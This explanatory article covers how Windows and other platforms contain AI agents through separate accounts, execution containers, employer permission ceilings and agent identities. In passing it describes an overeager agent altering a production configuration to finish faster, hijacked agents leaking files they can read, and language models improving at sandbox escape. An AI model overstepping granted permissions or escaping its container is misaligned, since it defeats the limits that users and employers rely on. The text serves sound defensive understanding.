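Programs that an agent launches on Windows, such as PowerShell or Python, normally inherit the user's permissions too, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* (2026). If the agent has its own account, the system records its permissions separately, so the owner can grant it fewer than the user has. For example, the agent might have access to the project folder but not to the folder with the user's SSH keys.

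A separate identity also makes actions easier to attribute. Suppose the server inventory is uploaded outside the company. If the log has only the user's name, an analyst has to work out from the process tree whether the user or the agent did it, which is difficult if the agent passed the job to a scheduler. Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, told reporters that Microsoft wants "clarity in the identity of the agent", according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft remakes Windows for an era of autonomous AI agents*.

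A company can then also disable the agent without cutting off the employee's access. By contrast, Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (2026) describes an older-style policy in Intune, its device-management service, that marks a laptop as non-compliant if it has a forbidden application installed. The company can then block the whole laptop from protected company resources until the employee uninstalls the application, even if the application is an agent that isn't running.

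An account doesn't fully identify an agent, though. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that ordinary system checks don't establish who built an agent, what code it runs or who authorised it to act. If one agent asks another to review and deploy some code, for example, the second can't tell from an account name whether anyone approved the deployment. *AgentKernel* proposes a new operating system layer in which agents carry cryptographic credentials to provide this information.

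### Agent accounts and the agent workspace

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes the agent accounts it built for Copilot Actions, an experimental assistant that clicks, types and scrolls in the user's applications. The feature is off by default. When the user turns it on, Windows creates a standard account for the agent, which works in an "agent workspace" with its own desktop and a limited view of the user's desktop. The user can watch the agent, take over from it, and share files with it much as they would with a family member who has an account on the same machine.

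In the preview, the agent started with access to certain personal folders, such as Documents, Downloads, Desktop and Pictures, and to anything open to every account on the machine. Many people keep most of their important files in those four folders. If `servers.csv` were in Documents, the agent's account could open it without further permission. The separate account would still protect files stored elsewhere, such as SSH keys.

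In November 2025 Microsoft put the workspace into private preview and added a registry for MCP servers, with a proxy between the servers and the applications that use them. By default, the registry shows agents only servers that are properly signed and declare what they need. Windows can also run a server under an agent's account, which is clearly better than running a file server with all the user's permissions. Developers can relax these requirements for testing, and an administrator can choose a looser policy for a group such as developers' machines, where most agents run.

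### Microsoft Execution Containers

Giving an agent its own desktop suits some tasks, but a coding agent needs to run hundreds of short commands quickly. In June 2026, Microsoft previewed Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which lets developers choose among several kinds of isolation and write the rules in one format. Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), says MXC is based on the principle that an agent "cannot be its own security authority." MXC became generally available on 7 October.

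A container works roughly like this:

1. The agent's developer lists what a task needs, such as folders to read, folders to change and network access.
2. The agent asks for a container with those permissions.
3. On a company machine with the right policy, Windows compares the request with the employer's limits.
4. MXC translates the permissions into the controls of the chosen container and starts the code inside it.
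5. If the code tries anything else, the container refuses, whatever the model decided.

In Microsoft's example, a coding agent has to update a website. It may change the site's code and read the production server's configuration, but may not alter that configuration. If an overeager agent tried to alter it to finish faster, the container would stop it.

This works because the danger is a change to a file. But read-only access doesn't stop the file's contents from leaving the laptop, so a container that allowed the status-report task would also allow the leak, as other sandboxes do.

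Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* lists four types of container in the release:

| Container | What keeps the agent's code apart | Suited to | State at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Limits on what a process and its children can reach | Generated code that has to run quickly | Available on Windows, macOS and Linux |
| Session | A separate Windows account, desktop and clipboard | Long tasks, or agents that operate applications | Available on Windows |
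| WSL | A Linux environment inside Windows | Linux developer tools | Available on Windows |
| Micro-virtual machine | Hardware virtualisation | Sensitive data or untrusted code | Experimental |

The process container is the lightest and runs within the user's own environment. The session container carries on the idea of the agent workspace. According to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), this container makes it harder for an agent to fake a window on the user's screen, inject keystrokes or read data from the user's session. Windows gives the session container either a local identity or one from Entra, Microsoft's identity service, and attributes everything in it to that identity.

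Both kinds still depend on the main Windows kernel, so a serious kernel bug could let code escape. A micro-virtual machine puts a hardware-backed boundary around the code, with less overhead than a full virtual machine. It is the strongest of the containers, but it is unfinished. Microsoft put it on the roadmap because research shows language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes.

It is not yet clear how strong the rest is. In June, Microsoft warned developers that some of the preview's policies allowed too much and that nobody should yet treat an MXC profile as a security boundary. It promised to correct those policies before wider release. General availability suggests that it has, but a determined attempt by outsiders to break out would be better evidence.

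#### Finding out what an agent needs

Developers often don't know which files an agent will need, and a missing permission can leave the agent stuck. MXC therefore has three modes. Enforcement mode blocks any action the rules don't allow. Learning mode also blocks these actions and records each refusal. Permissive mode allows and records them, although other Windows protections still apply. Clubic says the activity reports are available only for process containers on Windows.

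The reports should save developers a lot of guessing, but they cover only the tasks an agent has already done. An agent that worked on a website last week may need access to a database this week. Developers also have to read the reports carefully, because if someone hijacks the agent during a permissive run, the attacker's file accesses appear in the same list as the useful ones.

### Which agents use it

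JC's *Microsoft transforma o Windows em plataforma para inteligência híbrida* (2026) reports that Codex, GitHub Copilot, Replit and LM Studio supported MXC at release, and that agents from Anthropic, Perplexity and Meta would follow. Microsoft had announced in June that OpenClaw's main components could run on MXC.

"Supports MXC" can mean that a developer puts the whole agent in a container, or only its harness, its tools or the code that the model writes. Any part left outside the container keeps its usual access. In one demonstration, an agent called Sai uses MXC to stop shell commands from writing outside an allowed folder.

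Coding agents don't normally get a separate account. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a coding agent that runs in the user's session and runs its tool calls in containers. Windows can tag the agent's processes for attribution, and the page says Entra "will help" distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. So the agents developers use most get narrower permissions, but their main programs still share the user's account.

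NVIDIA's OpenShell is an open-source program for running autonomous agents in sandboxes, and on Windows it builds on MXC. Clubic's *Microsoft veut faire de Windows un vrai terrain d’exécution* (2026) lists features planned for businesses, including policy management, routing of requests to different models, and masking of personal data. OpenShell is aimed at agents that run continuously, whose owners would otherwise have to assemble these protections themselves. Masking could reduce the sensitive data a model receives, but the system has to recognise that data first, and a confidential list of servers may lack the familiar patterns of names and phone numbers.

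### How an employer sets limits

An employer can use Intune to limit what an agent's container may do. The administrator marks folders as denied, read-only or read-write, and decides whether the agent can access the network, for example to reach programs on the same machine or outside addresses. If an agent requests more access than the limits allow, Windows denies the request and returns enough information for the agent to submit a narrower one. The limits apply whatever permissions the developer chose, so a company could let every agent use project repositories but block them all from opening a credentials folder.

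Coverage is narrow for now. In November 2026 the ceiling applied to process containers, beginning with the command-line versions of GitHub Copilot and Codex, so it reached far fewer agents than Microsoft's discovery tools could find. *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, a review by an Intune specialist (Burgerhout, 2026), describes Intune's controls for local agents as a preview. According to Microsoft (2026), organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since May, but registering an agent doesn't put it in a container.

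IT-Administrator's *Microsoft gibt WSL Containers für Windows frei* reports that an administrator can forbid Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL) containers or restrict where their software comes from. Defender can also record activity inside them, which should help with a blind spot like the one that made Canale and Soulis's detector miss an agent.

Entra is meant to supply the identity. In October Microsoft announced that it was extending Entra's agent identities to local agents, including unfamiliar ones that its security sensors discover. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions* (2026) also describes "Dynamic Permissions", which grant an agent only what an approved task requires and expire when the task ends. An agent can't gain authority that its user lacks. If a company decides an agent has become risky, it can reduce the agent's permissions while the employee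 stays connected, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*.

Someone or something still has to work out what each task requires, and Claude Code's classifier did worst at exactly that kind of judgement.

### What this repairs

Windows now does something about most of the assumptions that older protections make about software, but the amount varies a lot:

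| Older assumption | What Windows adds | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A program's identity shows whether to trust it | Signatures that Microsoft can revoke | A web page can still misdirect a properly signed agent |
| Normal behaviour is stable enough to learn | Logs of the agent's activity, separate from the user's | The activity still changes with each task |
| Someone can list in advance what a program needs | Limits for each task, and reports of what an agent tried to use | Someone must still know what the next task needs |
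| Whatever runs under the user's account does what the user wants | Separate accounts and session containers | Coding agents still run in the user's session |
| Consequential choices are rare enough to confirm | Containers in which routine work needs no approval | A person still approves sensitive actions |
| Instructions and data arrive by separate routes | Nothing in the accounts or containers | Defender's scans may catch injected instructions |

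Operating systems are fixing the account assumption more completely than the others, at least for agents that run in their own session. This is useful even though it wouldn't prevent every prompt injection, because a hijacked agent with access to one folder can do far less damage than one with access to the user's whole profile.

### macOS, Linux and phones

MXC's process containers use existing sandboxing tools, Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux. Claude Code's own sandbox uses the same two. On either system, an owner can also create a second user account for an agent, but then has to set up file sharing by hand. macOS 27 allows some security products longer deadlines, which also give a person time to approve an agent's operation.

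Phones started with apps better isolated from each other than on laptops. Android gives each app its own user ID, so the kernel already separates an assistant from a banking app. Phones therefore have the opposite problem from laptops, because an assistant that can't reach other apps can't do much for its owner.

One solution is for the other app's developer to declare actions that an assistant may call. Apple's App Intents framework does this for Siri and the Shortcuts app. A notes app, for example, might offer "create a note" and leave out "delete everything". A rule about a declared action can be much more precise than a rule about files or network addresses, because the action has a known purpose. It can distinguish reading a message from sending one, although it can't detect whether the message contains something confidential.

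Android also has accessibility services, which can read the screen and press buttons in other apps once the user turns them on. They exist for people with disabilities, who may depend on them completely. An assistant with this access can use apps whose developers never planned for it, but the access also bypasses much of the separation between apps. Those apps may handle the assistant's taps the same way as the user's.

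Microsoft says employers can also use Intune to restrict copying, pasting and saving of work data in supported AI apps on iOS and Android, even on phones the employer doesn't manage. The app's developer has to build in support for these rules, which control where work data goes but not what an assistant does inside another app.

### Access to the user's files and logins

An agent in an empty account can do little harm, but it can't do much work either. It needs access to the project folder to prepare a status report, and to the user's photographs to sort them. Each thing the user shares reduces the separation between the agent and the user's files, and a user who tires of sharing folders one at a time may well share the whole profile.

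Logins are harder to divide between the user and the agent than files are. An agent ordering groceries from its own session needs to be signed in to the shop's website, and if it uses the user's login, the shop records an order from the user. Windows can attribute the browser's activity to the agent, but the shop can't. Unless the shop has some way to recognise the agent, it also can't block the agent without blocking the user. Microsoft can carry an agent's identity into Microsoft services through Entra, but a separate identity on the laptop doesn't by itself change how a bank or shop treats the agent.

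Containers also work only if developers choose to use them. Malware developers won't, and an agent's developer may decide that the extra failures aren't worth it. An employer's ceiling can't limit an agent that doesn't use a container. The employer can try to block that agent instead, but the preview of Intune's compliance policy can't select editor extensions, npm packages or standalone executables, which are common ways to install developer tools.

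### Who decides?

Four parties can limit an agent on Windows. Microsoft decides which limits exist and which agents may integrate with the system. An employer sets the most an agent may do on its machines. The agent's developer chooses permissions for each task, and the user decides whether to run the agent and what to share with it.

The simplest way to combine their rules is to let each party take permissions away but not add any. The agent may then do only what all four allow:

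allowed = platform ∩ employer ∩ developer ∩ user

Here ∩ means the overlap. Zou and colleagues use this principle in their proposed system, and ActPlane's inherited rules work in much the same way. No party's refusal can be overruled, so every conflict ends in a refusal.

That safe outcome can be the wrong one, since an employee may have a good reason to let an agent read a folder that the company has closed. The company owns the data and should probably have the final say, but the employee then has to find an administrator who understands the task. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) points out that Windows can enforce a rule, but the company still has to decide, for instance, whether a finance agent may combine customers' spreadsheets and who is responsible for its mistakes.

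The formula also requires that everyone can state their wishes in terms the system can enforce. A container controls only files and connections, so it can enforce "Deny this folder" but not "Use the inventory for checks but never reveal it," which is a rule about information flow.

A user may also want tighter limits than the developer chose. In the agent workspace, the user controls access beyond the starting folders, but with a process container, the developer writes the list of permissions and decides whether to offer the user a choice. Replit's demonstration lets the user select the folder its agent works in. But developers have some reason to request too much access, because an agent that keeps failing for lack of access looks worse than one that works.

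On a personal laptop, no employer sets an upper limit on what agents may do. An expert could write their own rules, but most people will accept whatever the developer and Microsoft chose. Microsoft's defaults are therefore especially important, and leaving Copilot Actions off until someone asks for it was sensible. Microsoft also sells agents that compete with the ones it regulates, so other developers have good reason to watch how it uses its power to revoke signatures.

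Employers have less control than the formula suggests, because staff can bypass company limits. Exame cites a PagerDuty survey of 1,250 professionals at large companies, in which 66% had used AI tools against company policy. If an employer sets its ceiling too low for people to get their work done, some will probably move the work to their own laptops, where the ceiling doesn't apply.
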